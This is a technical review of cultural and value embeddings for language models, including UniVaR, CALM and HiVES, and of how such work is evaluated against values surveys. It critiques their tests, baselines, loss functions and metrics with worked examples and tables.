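To show what the distances mean, the UniVaR paper prints five pairs of answers from distant sources and five from close ones, and names the values in each. Some of the contrasts are convincing. On whether to smoke marijuana where it is allowed, Aya's Chinese answer warns of prison and the death penalty, while JAIS's English answer weighs the health risks against relaxation and stress relief. The paper describes this as a contrast between security and personal freedom.

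The vaccination example is weaker. The paper describes it as a contrast between freedom of choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese. But ChatGPT's English answer mainly declines to give medical advice, and its Chinese answer recommends vaccination because it prevents disease, without mentioning other people. Both answers also suggest asking a doctor.

The paper gives ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as an example of distant sources on the vaccination question, but of close sources on a question about saving Hitler's life. SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian also appear as examples of both. This is a contradiction if the distances are between whole sources. If they are between individual answers, it suggests that the embedding captures more than the source, because an embedding that encoded only the source would keep the two apart on every question. The paper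 prints no distances for these examples, and the readers who named the values apparently knew which answers were meant to differ. Readers who didn't know could judge a random sample of pairs instead.

In another demonstration, the team retrained Phi-2, a small English-language model, to prefer answers that ChatGLM and SeaLLM had given in Chinese over answers given in English. They then measured how far Phi-2's average vector was from the average vectors of English and Chinese answers.

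| Training steps | Distance to English | Distance to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 3,000 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

During training, Phi-2's answers came to express different values, but their style changed too. Before training, its answer to a question about honouring traditional practices expressed a wish to explore the world as well. By the end, its answer was that traditional culture was more important. One late answer, that laughing at a friend's joke "can promote the promotion of friendship", reads like a poor translation.

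After 1,000 steps, Phi-2's answers already described its culture's traditions as dear to it, but its average vector had barely moved. The vector moved much more later, when some of Phi-2's English had become strange. The paper prints answers to only three questions, so this order may be chance, but it is what we would expect if UniVaR's distance depended more on style than on values.

### What test would separate values from source?

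A better test would vary the values and the source independently. Researchers could ask several models, in several languages, to answer the same question twice, once in favour of tradition and once in favour of independence. People who hadn't seen the instructions would check that each answer expressed the intended value.

Each comparison would then use three answers to one question. For example, Mixtral's French answer favouring tradition could be compared with Aya's Turkish answer favouring tradition and with Mixtral's French answer favouring independence. A perfect value embedding would put the two answers favouring tradition closer together in every comparison, while an embedding that recorded only the source would always put the two Mixtral answers closer together. Grouping texts by topic wouldn't help, because all three answers concern the same question.

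Answers written on instruction may be more one-sided than ordinary ones. To check for this, researchers could also have people label the models' existing answers by the value each one puts first. They could then test whether answers with the same value are closer together than answers with different values, using only pairs of answers from different models and languages.

UniVaR would probably struggle with the three-answer test, because it was trained to give similar embeddings to all answers from one source, whatever they recommend. It might still do better than LaBSE or Nomic Embed, and that would be much stronger evidence that it measures values than its current lead is.

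Another useful check would be to train a second copy of the network on the same 42 model-language pairs' answers to questions about cooking, software and other neutral subjects. This copy could learn the models' habits and the traces of translation but very little about their values. If it scored close to 20% on UniVaR's identification test, those habits and traces would be enough to explain UniVaR's result. If it scored no better than LaBSE, UniVaR must have learned something from the answers to value questions that is missing from the neutral answers.

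## Do the newer value embeddings improve on UniVaR?

Two newer embeddings outscore UniVaR, each on a different test. CALM is about two percentage points more accurate on the UniVaR identification test, with a model roughly 240 times as large. HiVES is better at placing texts with the same value label close together, but unlike UniVaR, it was trained with such labels.

### How CALM turns a text into a vector

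*CALM* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and as a preprint in January 2026. It aims for a language model that adapts to the user's culture, which is a broader goal than UniVaR's. In the paper's opening example, an assistant makes someone from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, uncomfortable by recommending beef.

CALM is built on Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and divides what that model extracts from a text into three streams. The task stream holds what the text is about and what the writer wants. The explicit stream holds cultural concepts such as idioms, honorifics and titles, and it learns them by filling in hidden expressions. The latent stream holds tone, formality and indirectness. It learns to classify a sentence's cultural style and values, using rough labels based on the text's language, region or community.

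In the invented request "Professor Tanaka, I wonder if you might have a moment to look at my draft," the task is to get feedback, the title "Professor" is an explicit concept, and the hesitant phrasing is a latent signal.

CALM then applies contrastive learning to the explicit and latent streams separately. It matches texts that have similar meanings and the same cultural label, such as a country or language group, and treats texts with other labels as mismatches. UniVaR instead matches answers from the same model-language pair, whatever their topic. If a pair appears twice in a batch, UniVaR's formula can treat its answers as mismatches, while CALM's formula never does this to texts with the same label.

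Matching texts on meaning, though, could let the network find matches by topic and learn nothing about culture. For example, a French text about weddings might be matched with another French text about weddings, while the unmatched texts are a Turkish one about taxes and a Korean one about cooking. Choosing unmatched texts on the same topic would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

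CALM next sorts each stream into five clusters. A text can belong partly to several clusters, but its membership becomes more concentrated during training as a temperature setting falls from 1 to 0.2. For example, if a text scored 0.5 higher for one of two clusters, that cluster's share would rise from 62% to 92% as the temperature fell, ignoring the random noise the method adds.

Cross-attention links the two streams. For each latent cluster, it calculates how relevant each explicit cluster is and mixes them in those proportions, so a deferential tone might draw mostly on honorifics. The result goes to 12 small networks called experts, four for each of three aspects of communication: how much people leave unsaid, how they handle politeness and social distance, and what they consider appropriate to say. Each expert scores the texts and processes those with the highest scores. Only the experts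 on appropriateness draw on theories of values, Hofstede's and Schwartz's.

CALM combines the experts' outputs and adds the explicit and latent features back in to get a vector for the text's culture. When it has to produce an answer, CALM also runs a self-correction loop. A small decoder turns the vector into an instruction, such as a reminder of what is customary in a hierarchical society, and the model drafts an answer. Another network estimates which culture the draft reflects. If this estimate differs too much from the vector, CALM revises the vector and redrafts the answer, at most once.

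UniVaR is designed to keep writing style out of its embedding, whereas tone and formality are among the main features CALM uses. CALM could therefore score higher on the UniVaR identification test without capturing values any better.

### CALM's scores on UniVaR's test

The table compares the two embeddings on each of the test's four sources of questions.

| Source of questions | UniVaR, k-NN | CALM, k-NN | UniVaR, linear probe | CALM, linear probe |
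|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 21.1% | 23.3% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| PVQ-RR | 17.5% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| GLOBE | 21.3% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| ValuePrism | 21.5% | 23.7% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Average | 20.4% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% |

CALM leads by 2.0 to 2.5 points in every case. For comparison, UniVaR's k-NN score rose by 1.7 points when its developers allowed up to five answers per view instead of one.

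The main results table in *CALM* gives higher scores, 23.9% by k-NN and 23.0% by linear probe. Both are higher than CALM's score on any of the four sources, so they can't be averages of the four. UniVaR's main scores do equal its averages across the four sources. CALM's may come from a separate run on all the questions together, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the averages above are the safer comparison.

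### Which model and data produced these scores?

CALM has 32.9 billion parameters and UniVaR has 137 million. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR's base model, Nomic Embed, before and after training, so we know how much the training added. The CALM team didn't report a score for Qwen3-32B without CALM's additions or with UniVaR's training, and either version could match CALM.

The team argues that CALM's design explains its results, not its size, but in the team's own experiments the step from 8 to 32 billion parameters mattered more than any part of the design. These experiments used another test, in which models judge whether statements about cultures are true. CALM had F1 scores of 77%, 81% and 89% when built on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Removing the part with the clusters, cross-attention and experts lowered the largest version's score by nine points, and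 removing contrastive learning lowered it by two. The team didn't repeat these experiments on UniVaR's test.

The training data are also unclear. *CALM* describes the UniVaR dataset as about a million question-answer pairs from 15 models in 25 languages, but UniVaR was trained on only eight of those models and 12 of the languages. If CALM trained on answers from all 15 models, its training data covered every source in the test, while UniVaR's covered only a third of them. That difference alone could produce a two-point lead. *CALM*'s reproducibility checklist cites an appendix for the split between training and test data, but the appendix doesn't give one for this dataset.

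The paper also does not specify which cultural label the UniVaR answers had. If the label was the language, training pulled ChatGPT's French answers towards Mixtral's, which helps identify French but does not help tell the two models apart. If the label was the model-language pair, CALM trained on the same categories that the test uses, as UniVaR did for its 42 pairs.

The published operation count also raises the question of whether CALM processed full answers. The paper reports 1.29 trillion operations for each UniVaR sample. A model of this size needs about 66 billion operations per token (word piece), so the total covers only about 20 tokens, or 40 if the team counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation. A typical question in the test takes up 20 tokens, and many answers run to 40 words or more. Either the published count is wrong or CALM processed little more than the question.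 A question can contain traces of the language it was translated from, but it doesn't contain the values expressed in the answer.

### Did the CALM team rerun the older models?

The newer paper almost certainly did not retrain the linear probes for the older embeddings. Of the 91 scores that both papers report for these embeddings, including UniVaR, on the identification test, 90 agree to two decimal places. Retraining dozens of probes would have changed at least the last digit of many scores.

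The exception looks like a copying error. For MPNet, a general sentence embedding, the linear-probe score on ValuePrism is 6.87% in the UniVaR paper and 8.47% in *CALM*. Both papers give MPNet an overall score of 4.73%, which is the average of its four scores only if the ValuePrism score is 6.87%.

Copying published scores is common, and it's fine if the new model is tested on exactly the same data. Here that means the same answers from the same chatbots, split in the same way between the labelled examples and the test. If the CALM team generated or split the answers differently, a two-point gap could come from the data. The team also left out the row for Nomic Embed, which shows how UniVaR's base model performs before UniVaR's training.

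### Does CALM rely less on traces of translation?

CALM was also evaluated on the control test, which measures how well an embedding reveals the original language of speeches translated into English. A lower score is better. The table includes the four versions of UniVaR, which differ in the maximum number of answers per view.

| Embedding | Original language, sentence alone | Original language, question and answer | UniVaR identification test, k-NN |
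|---|---|---|---|
| UniVaR, 1 answer | 8.3% | 18.3% | 18.7% |
| UniVaR, 5 answers (default) | 8.4% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| UniVaR, 20 answers | 8.3% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| UniVaR, 80 answers | 8.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| CALM | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.6% |

*CALM* compares itself only with the default version of UniVaR and concludes that its embedding depends less on traces of translation. But two other versions of UniVaR score lower than CALM on this measure in the question-and-answer format. On single sentences, all five embeddings score below the roughly 11% that guessing would give, so the differences there aren't meaningful.

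CALM scores low on this control and highest on the identification test, which counts in its favour. The low control score is a little surprising, because CALM's training used labels based partly on language. The speeches may differ too much from CALM's training texts for it to use what it learned about languages.

CALM does not repeat UniVaR's other control, which used questions about neutral subjects such as programming. The control matters more for CALM than it did for UniVaR, because style is part of CALM's design.

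### HiVES starts from value labels

HiVES (hierarchical value embedding space) is the embedding in VALUEFLOW, the project by Kim and colleagues that also produced the value-intensity database. They trained it on about 120,000 different texts from six existing collections, including ValueNet, ValuePrism and the arguments from the 2023 contest.

Each text has a place in one of four hierarchies. The hierarchy for Schwartz's values has up to three levels, for example self-transcendence, benevolence, and caring. The others cover Moral Foundations Theory, human rights, and seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing harm one has done.

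The panel of seven language models described earlier chooses a category at each level. The models then vote on whether the text supports the value (+1), opposes it (−1) or is unrelated to it (0), and the median vote becomes the text's direction. If the votes are too scattered, the panel tries again one level up, and the team drops texts that are still unresolved.

A hierarchy can't represent Schwartz's circle. On the circle, power is next to security and opposite universalism, but in the hierarchy each of the three is in a different top-level branch. HiVES's training therefore treats power as equally unrelated to security and universalism.

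### The hierarchical loss

HiVES trains in two stages, and its first stage works within each theory. Two texts match at a given level if they share all categories down to that level and have the same direction. The loss for level v is

L_v = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (1/|P_v(i)|) Σⱼ −ln( e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₐ e^(sᵢₐ) )

Here I is the batch of texts, P_v(i) is the set of texts j that match text i at level v, and a runs over every text in the batch except i. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, divided by a temperature. The full loss is the average over the V levels:

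L_hier = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_V) / V

Suppose text i supports caring, and the batch has four other texts.

| Text | Supports | Cosine with text i | Share of the total | −ln(share) | Matches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caring | 0.6 | 64% | 0.44 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | Dependability | 0.5 | 24% | 1.44 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| C | Tolerance | 0.4 | 9% | 2.44 | Level 1 |
| D | Power | 0.3 | 3% | 3.44 | None |

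With a temperature of 0.1, the loss for text i is 0.44 at level 3, where only A matches. It is 0.94 at level 2, the average for A and B, and 1.44 at level 1, the average for A, B and C. Averaging the three levels gives 0.94.

Because A counts as a match at three levels, B at two and C at one, the loss for text i is lowest when A has 61% of the total, B 28%, C 11% and D nothing. Training therefore arranges texts by how closely their values are related, whereas UniVaR's loss only separates matches from mismatches. A text that *opposes* caring never counts as a match for text i, so training pushes it away as it does D.

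### Connecting the four theories

The first stage does nothing to place texts about benevolence, from Schwartz's theory, near texts about care, from Moral Foundations Theory. So for the second stage, Kim and colleagues created 274 anchors, which are short descriptions of situations that occur across theories. To create them, they embedded all the texts with a larger Qwen3 model, grouped them into about 500 clusters, and had GPT-4.1 summarise the central texts of each cluster in one sentence. They then removed small clusters, merged near-duplicates and reviewed the borderline cases.

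In an example from their slides, Kim and colleagues link the text "stealing bread to save a starving child" to the shared concept "helping others", which connects benevolence, care, the duty of beneficence and the right to aid.

The second stage keeps the hierarchical loss and adds two multiple-choice tasks like UniVaR's, in which the network has to pick a text's own anchor from among the others:

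L = L_hier + 0.5 × L_ind + 1.0 × L_theory

L_ind is the loss for individual anchors, and L_theory is the loss for theory-level anchors. This stage also uses a list of 407 plainly worded values, duties and rights, such as "duty to obey traffic laws". The first stage runs for 450,000 steps and the second for 50,000.

The anchors partly counteract the labels, because clusters of general-purpose embeddings tend to group texts by topic. For example, the cluster for one published anchor, "sacrificing someone to save others", includes texts about a person who gives their life to save children from a burning church and a player who sacrifices teammates to win a game. Training pulls both texts towards this anchor, although the first expresses care for others and the second looks more like achievement.

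### How HiVES compares with UniVaR

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR and with its own base model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, before any value training. They used three measures.

Ranking accuracy measures whether texts with closer labels have more similar vectors. For a text that supports caring, the correct order from most to least similar is other texts that support caring, texts that oppose it, texts about dependability, texts about the other self-transcendence values, and then all other texts. The score is the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing would give 50%.

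The similarity correlation compares the cosine for each pair of texts with a score for how much their labels overlap. A pair gets one point for each shared level and half a point for the same direction.

Orthogonality measures whether different values have independent directions in the embedding. A value's direction runs from the average embedding of texts that oppose it to the average embedding of texts that support it. Two values score 1 if their directions are at right angles, and 0 if they point the same or opposite ways.

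HiVES beat both baselines on all three measures, for Schwartz's values and for moral foundations. The paper reports improvements of over 20% for ranking and over 50% for correlation, but does not specify whether these are percentage points. It shows the scores only in a chart.

The comparison with the untuned Qwen3 model is a control that CALM lacks. This comparison shows that value training changed the embedding in the intended direction, and that HiVES's lead doesn't come only from a newer base model.

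Beating UniVaR on these measures is much less of an achievement. The test scores an embedding against the same kind of labels that HiVES trained on, from the same panel of models. If the panel systematically mislabels a value, HiVES scores higher for reproducing the error. Kim and colleagues also don't mention holding out any texts for the test. At 64 texts per step, the first stage alone would go through each text about 240 times, so HiVES could have memorised many of the labels.

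UniVaR's training pushed two models' answers apart even when the answers gave the same advice, which this test penalises. The test's format also differs from UniVaR's training data, which paired questions with full answers, while many of the test texts are single sentences such as "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game."

The measures also have problems. A text that supports caring and one that opposes it get an overlap score of 3 out of 3.5, so an embedding scores well by giving two people with opposite attitudes to caring nearly the same vector. HiVES's loss, by contrast, pushes those vectors apart. An embedding that groups texts by topic would score well on this part of the test, since "I helped the old lady up" and "I did not help the old lady up" share almost every word.

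The score rewards orthogonality, which conflicts with Schwartz's theory. Under that theory, benevolence and universalism should point in similar directions and power and universalism in opposite ones, but both patterns lower the score. An embedding with no information about values could even score well, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

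ValuesML would provide a fairer test, because experts labelled its sentences and it isn't among HiVES's training collections. Researchers could run k-NN on the vectors from HiVES, UniVaR and the untuned Qwen3 model to see which best recovers the experts' labels. This would also show whether HiVES works on news and manifestos.

### Other languages and Buddhist values

Kim and colleagues extended VALUEFLOW to Arabic, Chinese and Korean, and to Buddhist ethics. For each language, they took 10,000 documents from CulturaX, a large multilingual text collection, and had a language model extract passages that express values. For Buddhism, they collected discussions from Reddit and extracted items such as mindfulness, non-attachment, karma and impermanence.

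These extensions cover the intensity database and experiments on steering what models write, but not HiVES. The paper has no results for the embedding in languages other than English. The Buddhist list also stretches the definition of a value, because impermanence is a belief about the world, not a goal.

### Why the results don't give one ranking

| | UniVaR | CALM | HiVES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that training pulls together | Same model and language | Same cultural label, similar meaning | Same value and direction |
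| Labels | Source of the answer | Language, region or community | Values, duties and rights |
| Base model | Nomic Embed | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Parameters | 137 million | 32.9 billion | About 600 million |
| Main test | UniVaR identification test | UniVaR identification test | Agreement with value hierarchies |
| Result | 20.4% by k-NN | 22.6% by k-NN | Ranking over 20% better than the baselines |

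CALM and HiVES both beat UniVaR, but we can't tell which of them is better, because neither team tested the other's model. We can't compare the size of their leads either, because CALM's two-point lead is in the share of answers traced to the right source, while HiVES's 20% lead is in the share of text pairs put in the right order.

The two tests can also reward opposite things. HiVES might do badly on the UniVaR identification test because it represents values well, since different models often give the same advice. If CALM places texts by tone and politeness, it might do badly on the hierarchy test.

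A test in which the same models argue for different values would compare all three more fairly, and the three teams have released code that should make it possible. CALM would be the hardest to run because it needs more than 67 GB of graphics memory.

### Other value representations from 2026

Some recent work represents values with a few named numbers instead of a long vector. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that gives each situation ten scores between 0 and 1, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. We can look up the score for tradition directly, which we can't do with UniVaR.

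But a score named after a value may not measure that value. These scores are attention weights, which indicate how much the network drew on each value in its calculations. To interpret them, the paper lists the words that go with high scores for each value. It links "confused" to conformity and "creativity" to achievement, although Schwartz's theory places creativity under self-direction. Comparing the scores with human labels would show whether these are isolated cases.

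*Do LLMs Have Values?* builds its map from World Values Survey answers. It groups the respondents by their value scores, describes each group by its three highest values, and records its share of the sample. Because the survey answers determine the map, adding another language model doesn't move the existing points. A model's position therefore shows which known group of people has similar scores, which a position on UniVaR's map doesn't show. However, the map can place only things that already have ten value scores, so placing a newspaper article would first require a value detector.

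## What is new cross-cultural work compared with?

Researchers compare new cross-cultural methods with older methods or with people's answers to values surveys. Many of the older methods are easy to outperform, and studies leave out some of the most useful comparisons. Surveys are a better reference because they record what people say matters to them. But surveys and text analysis measure different things, and a language model's answers to survey questions can change with the wording of the questions.

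### Older methods as baselines

The table lists the main baselines in this field, including two projects that use survey data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns survey answers into texts for training language models. Kim and colleagues use value profiles to predict answers in OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion-poll questions.

| Baseline | Tests that use it | What beating it shows |
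|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | UniVaR, PLURAL, 2024 contest | The method has some information about the right answer |
| Every value for every text | 2023 contest | The program uses the text, and not only the fact that some values are common |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Both contests | The program improves on a standard classifier with the same training data |
| GloVe, BERT and LaBSE embeddings | UniVaR, CALM | Special training adds something to general knowledge of language |
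| The base model before value training | UniVaR, HiVES | The gain comes from the training, not from a newer base model |
| UniVaR | CALM, HiVES | CALM is slightly better at finding an answer's source, and HiVES at following value labels |
| A prompt naming the group | PLURAL, OpinionQA | The method adds to what the model already associates with the group |

GloVe dates from 2014, BERT from 2018 and LaBSE from 2020, and nobody trained any of them to find values or recognise chatbots. UniVaR's lead over them shows, as expected, that training on chatbots' answers helps a model tell chatbots apart. *CALM* repeats the comparison, but its large lead over BERT adds little to what its small lead over UniVaR already shows.

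A recent general-purpose embedding would be a harder baseline to beat, but of the three value embeddings, only HiVES is compared with one, its own base model from 2025. Another useful baseline would be a classifier that uses only language or style, which researchers could build from function words and formatting. A classifier that recognised only the language could roughly match UniVaR's score on UniVaR's own test.

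These comparisons also rarely include a strong prompted model. On the arguments from the 2023 contest, GPT-4o with a good prompt did slightly better than the winner, so a classifier that beats only BERT may still be worse than a prompted model. For embeddings, the equivalent baseline would be a language model that reads two answers and judges whether they express the same values.

Finally, most tests don't include a human score, which makes it hard to judge how much a program could still improve. A program that scored 0.56 on a contest's test would have little room left if a trained annotator who had not seen the official labels scored 0.60, but plenty if the annotator scored 0.85. The test of CLAVE is an exception because it included crowdworkers.

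### Measuring the distance to a survey

To compare a text with a survey, researchers need to describe both in the same form. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) represents a country by the share of respondents who take the "for" side on each topic. Other studies use the average answer to each question, or the full distribution of answers.

One simple measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance. For distributions P and Q over the same list of values, it is

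D(P, Q) = ½ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ − Qₖ|)

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and equals the share of one distribution that would have to move to match the other.

In this invented example, the survey columns give the share of people who rank each value highest, and the newspaper column gives each value's share of the labels a detector assigned.

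| Value | Survey, country A | Newspapers, country A | Survey, country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| Security | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Self-direction | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Power | 10% | 35% | 10% |

Country A's newspapers differ from its survey by 30, 10, 5 and 25 percentage points. These add up to 70, and the distance is half of that, or 0.35. Country B's survey is only 0.10 away from country A's. Even a profile that gives each value 25% is 0.20 away, so it describes country A's people better than the newspapers do.

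A distance of 0.35 therefore means little until we know what a simple guess would score. The hardest simple guess to beat is that the results will match a similar country's survey. The example also compares shares of people with shares of labels. These could differ even if the detector made no mistakes, because journalists write about power more than their readers care about it.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the answers are. Suppose everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, while one model always answers 2 and another always answers 10. Both models have a distance of 1 from the country, although the first is nearly right. *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a test built from World Values Survey answers, gives this example to show the same fault in KL divergence, another common measure. It uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far the model's answers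 have to move to match the country's. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the model that answers 2 is 0.11 away and the model that answers 10 is 1 away.

The same problem arises with a list of values. On Schwartz's circle, security is next to conformity and opposite self-direction, but total variation distance treats a shift from security to either one the same. A Wasserstein distance could use the circle to count the shift to conformity as smaller.

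Such distances can be compared with the differences between human populations. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gaps between countries' mean answers. The result was 0.009 for the United States and the UK and 0.069 for Germany and Iran, which correspond to typical gaps of about 9% and 26% of the scale. By this measure, a model 0.02 from American answers is about as close to them as one Western country is to another.

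### Turning survey answers into texts

PLURAL uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do or prioritise, and dropped those about facts or personal habits.

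A language model received a respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions. It wrote a request for advice, a reply that fits the respondent's answers, and a reply that takes a contrasting position. A second step expanded the replies to the usual length of a chatbot's answer. This produced about 500,000 sets of texts, all in English, so traces of translation can't reveal the country as they might with UniVaR.

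To check whether national differences remain after this process, the team tried to predict whether a respondent came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. They embedded each reply with a general-purpose model, subtracted the rejected reply's embedding from the preferred one's, and averaged these differences for each respondent. The subtraction largely removes anything the two replies share, such as the topic.

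| What the classifier was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The respondent's survey answers | 89.4% |
| The respondent's average vector from PLURAL's texts | 78.0% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 20.0% |

The raw survey answers are an unusually good reference point because they show roughly how much information the vectors could preserve. The vectors seem to preserve most of it. But predicting a country from a vector has the same weakness as the UniVaR identification test, because any difference between countries helps the prediction, whether or not it is a difference in values.

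The demographic profile is the most likely source of leakage here. If the profile led the model to mention a joint family household or a Shinto shrine more often in the preferred reply than in the rejected one, the subtraction would not remove that clue. The team could test this by giving the model a Brazilian's survey answers with an Indian's profile. If the classifier then chose India, it would be relying on the profile.

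Agarwal and colleagues also trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of the five countries. They gave each version 900 everyday dilemmas based on the nine GLOBE dimensions, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between these scores and GLOBE's scores for the country's managers.

| Method | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 1.4% to 6.3% lower, not significant |
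| Prompt giving the country's GLOBE scores | Inconsistent, often no better than the untrained model |
| Training on PLURAL | 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India) lower |

The result in the middle row is odd because that prompt contains the right answers. A small model probably can't turn "uncertainty avoidance: 4.2" into advice about a dilemma. A larger model might be able to, so this is weak evidence that training works better than prompting in general.

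The team's comparison with invented personas is more convincing. For India, they also generated texts from invented personas instead of survey respondents, using the same procedure and the same amount of data. Training on these texts lowered the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for PLURAL's texts. Real survey answers seem to add information that a language model can't supply by itself.

The main results do not include a test of how well each trained model matches other countries' profiles. Such a test matters because the five trained models were very similar, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Training may have moved all of them in the same direction, for example towards more respect for hierarchy, which would reduce the error for several countries at once. If the model trained on Indian answers matched Brazil's profile as well as the model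 trained on Brazilian answers did, the improvement would not be specific to a country.

Evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies from the trained and untrained models blind, choosing the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They chose the trained model's reply with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not significant. The team had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so these figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use.

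### Personal values and perceived community values

PLURAL's evaluators judged what is typical of their country, while its survey respondents had mostly given their own views. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separate these two perspectives. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in questionnaires on Schwartz's and Hofstede's values twice, first giving their own views and then what they believed most people in their culture would say. They then answered questions about specific situations from both perspectives, ranking the values that matter and writing an answer.

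One participant from Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Answering for the community, the participant ranked modesty in public first and rewarding achievement second. Answering for themselves, they ranked rewarding achievement first and left modesty out. A value detector given only one of these answers would label that answer correctly but could be wrong about the person or the community.

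Yao and colleagues also had language models answer as members of each culture. In nearly every culture, the models' profiles were closer to what people believe their community values than to what they value themselves. This makes sense if models learn about a culture mainly from what people write about it. The finding also means a model can match a country's reputation while being wrong about what its people value, and a test whose human judges assess what is "typical" would give it a high score for doing so.

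The team also used the dataset to test the questionnaires. They took pairs of values that a participant had ranked one above the other in some situation and checked whether the participant's questionnaire scores put them in the same order. The scores matched the ranking about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If that figure is right, survey profiles are a poor guide to how people apply their values in a particular case. But the figure may understate the connection. The test counted only values that the participant had picked as relevant, so it didn't measure how well the questionnaire predicts which values people pick. GPT-5.4 also had to assign each of the participants' phrases, such as "keeping promises", to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values, and its mistakes would pull the result towards 50%.

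Topic clearly affects the ranking, though. Conformity had a larger share of the weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but a smaller share in questions about personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). If one country's texts are mostly about law and another's are mostly about careers, a comparison of their values will partly measure the difference in topics.

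People's preferences between chatbot answers are an even less direct reference for their values. The team examined feedback on 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an earlier collection. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values as a reason for the preference, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

### Placing survey respondents in Schwartz's scheme

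To score people on Schwartz's ten values using the World Values Survey, researchers have to decide which questions count towards which value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* scores about 95,000 respondents this way and sorts them into five types. The largest, "Curious Idealist", has 37% of them, and the smallest, "Dynamic Challenger", has about 10%. Every country contains a mixture of types, and countries differ mainly in the proportions.

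The study then places 106 language models in the same ten-value space, using 150,000 queries for each model. It measures distance with a version of the Wasserstein distance that compares both the average and the spread. The largest distance between two countries is 0.484, and most of the models are further than that from even their closest country. Among 21 representative models, 11 have less varied answers than the population of any country.

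These results depend on the mapping from questions to values, which shows signs of problems. In the study's table, power is the second-highest value for humanity as a whole, but surveys designed to measure Schwartz's values consistently put it near the bottom. The text also describes the Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, whereas the table lists their top values as power, universalism and conformity. If the mapping inflates power in everyone's scores, the distances between models and countries are hard to interpret.

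Researchers could check the scores from the World Values Survey mapping against the European Social Survey, whose 2023–24 round included 21 questions written to measure Schwartz's values and covered 29 European countries and Israel. If a country is in both surveys and the two sets of scores rank its values differently, the error is more likely to be in the mapping. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey questions to compare models from four companies with people of different nationalities and social backgrounds.

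### Surveys or narratives as training data

If survey answers capture a culture's values, training a model on those answers should help it with other tasks in that culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested this for ten cultures, each represented by a language and one or two countries. They trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each culture and had the adapted models judge whether texts from all ten cultures were offensive. The training data came from the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about the culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short example situations.

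The distinctiveness measure divides the score of a culture's own adapter on that culture's texts by the best score any adapter gets on them, then averages these ratios across cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the best adapter, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea's ratio is 0.9. An average of 1 means that every culture's own adapter does best on its texts.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
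|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on survey answers alone blurs the differences between cultures and that narratives make cultures more distinct. Combining survey answers with NormAd did give the highest result for each of these models, but only Llama's gain was large, and the gains disappeared when Wikipedia was also added.

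A high result on this measure also can't prove that the adapters are distinct. If all ten were identical, each would tie for the best score on every culture's texts, so every ratio would be 1 and the overall result would be a perfect 1. Comparing each culture's own adapter with the average of the other nine would fix this.

The study does show that scores can improve without better knowledge of values. Llama's share of unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the question, fell from 21% to 11% after training on survey answers. A model can gain several points on a cultural test just by learning to answer in the right format. A good control would train another adapter on survey questions with random answers, which would teach the format but nothing about values.

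### Predicting the opinions of American groups

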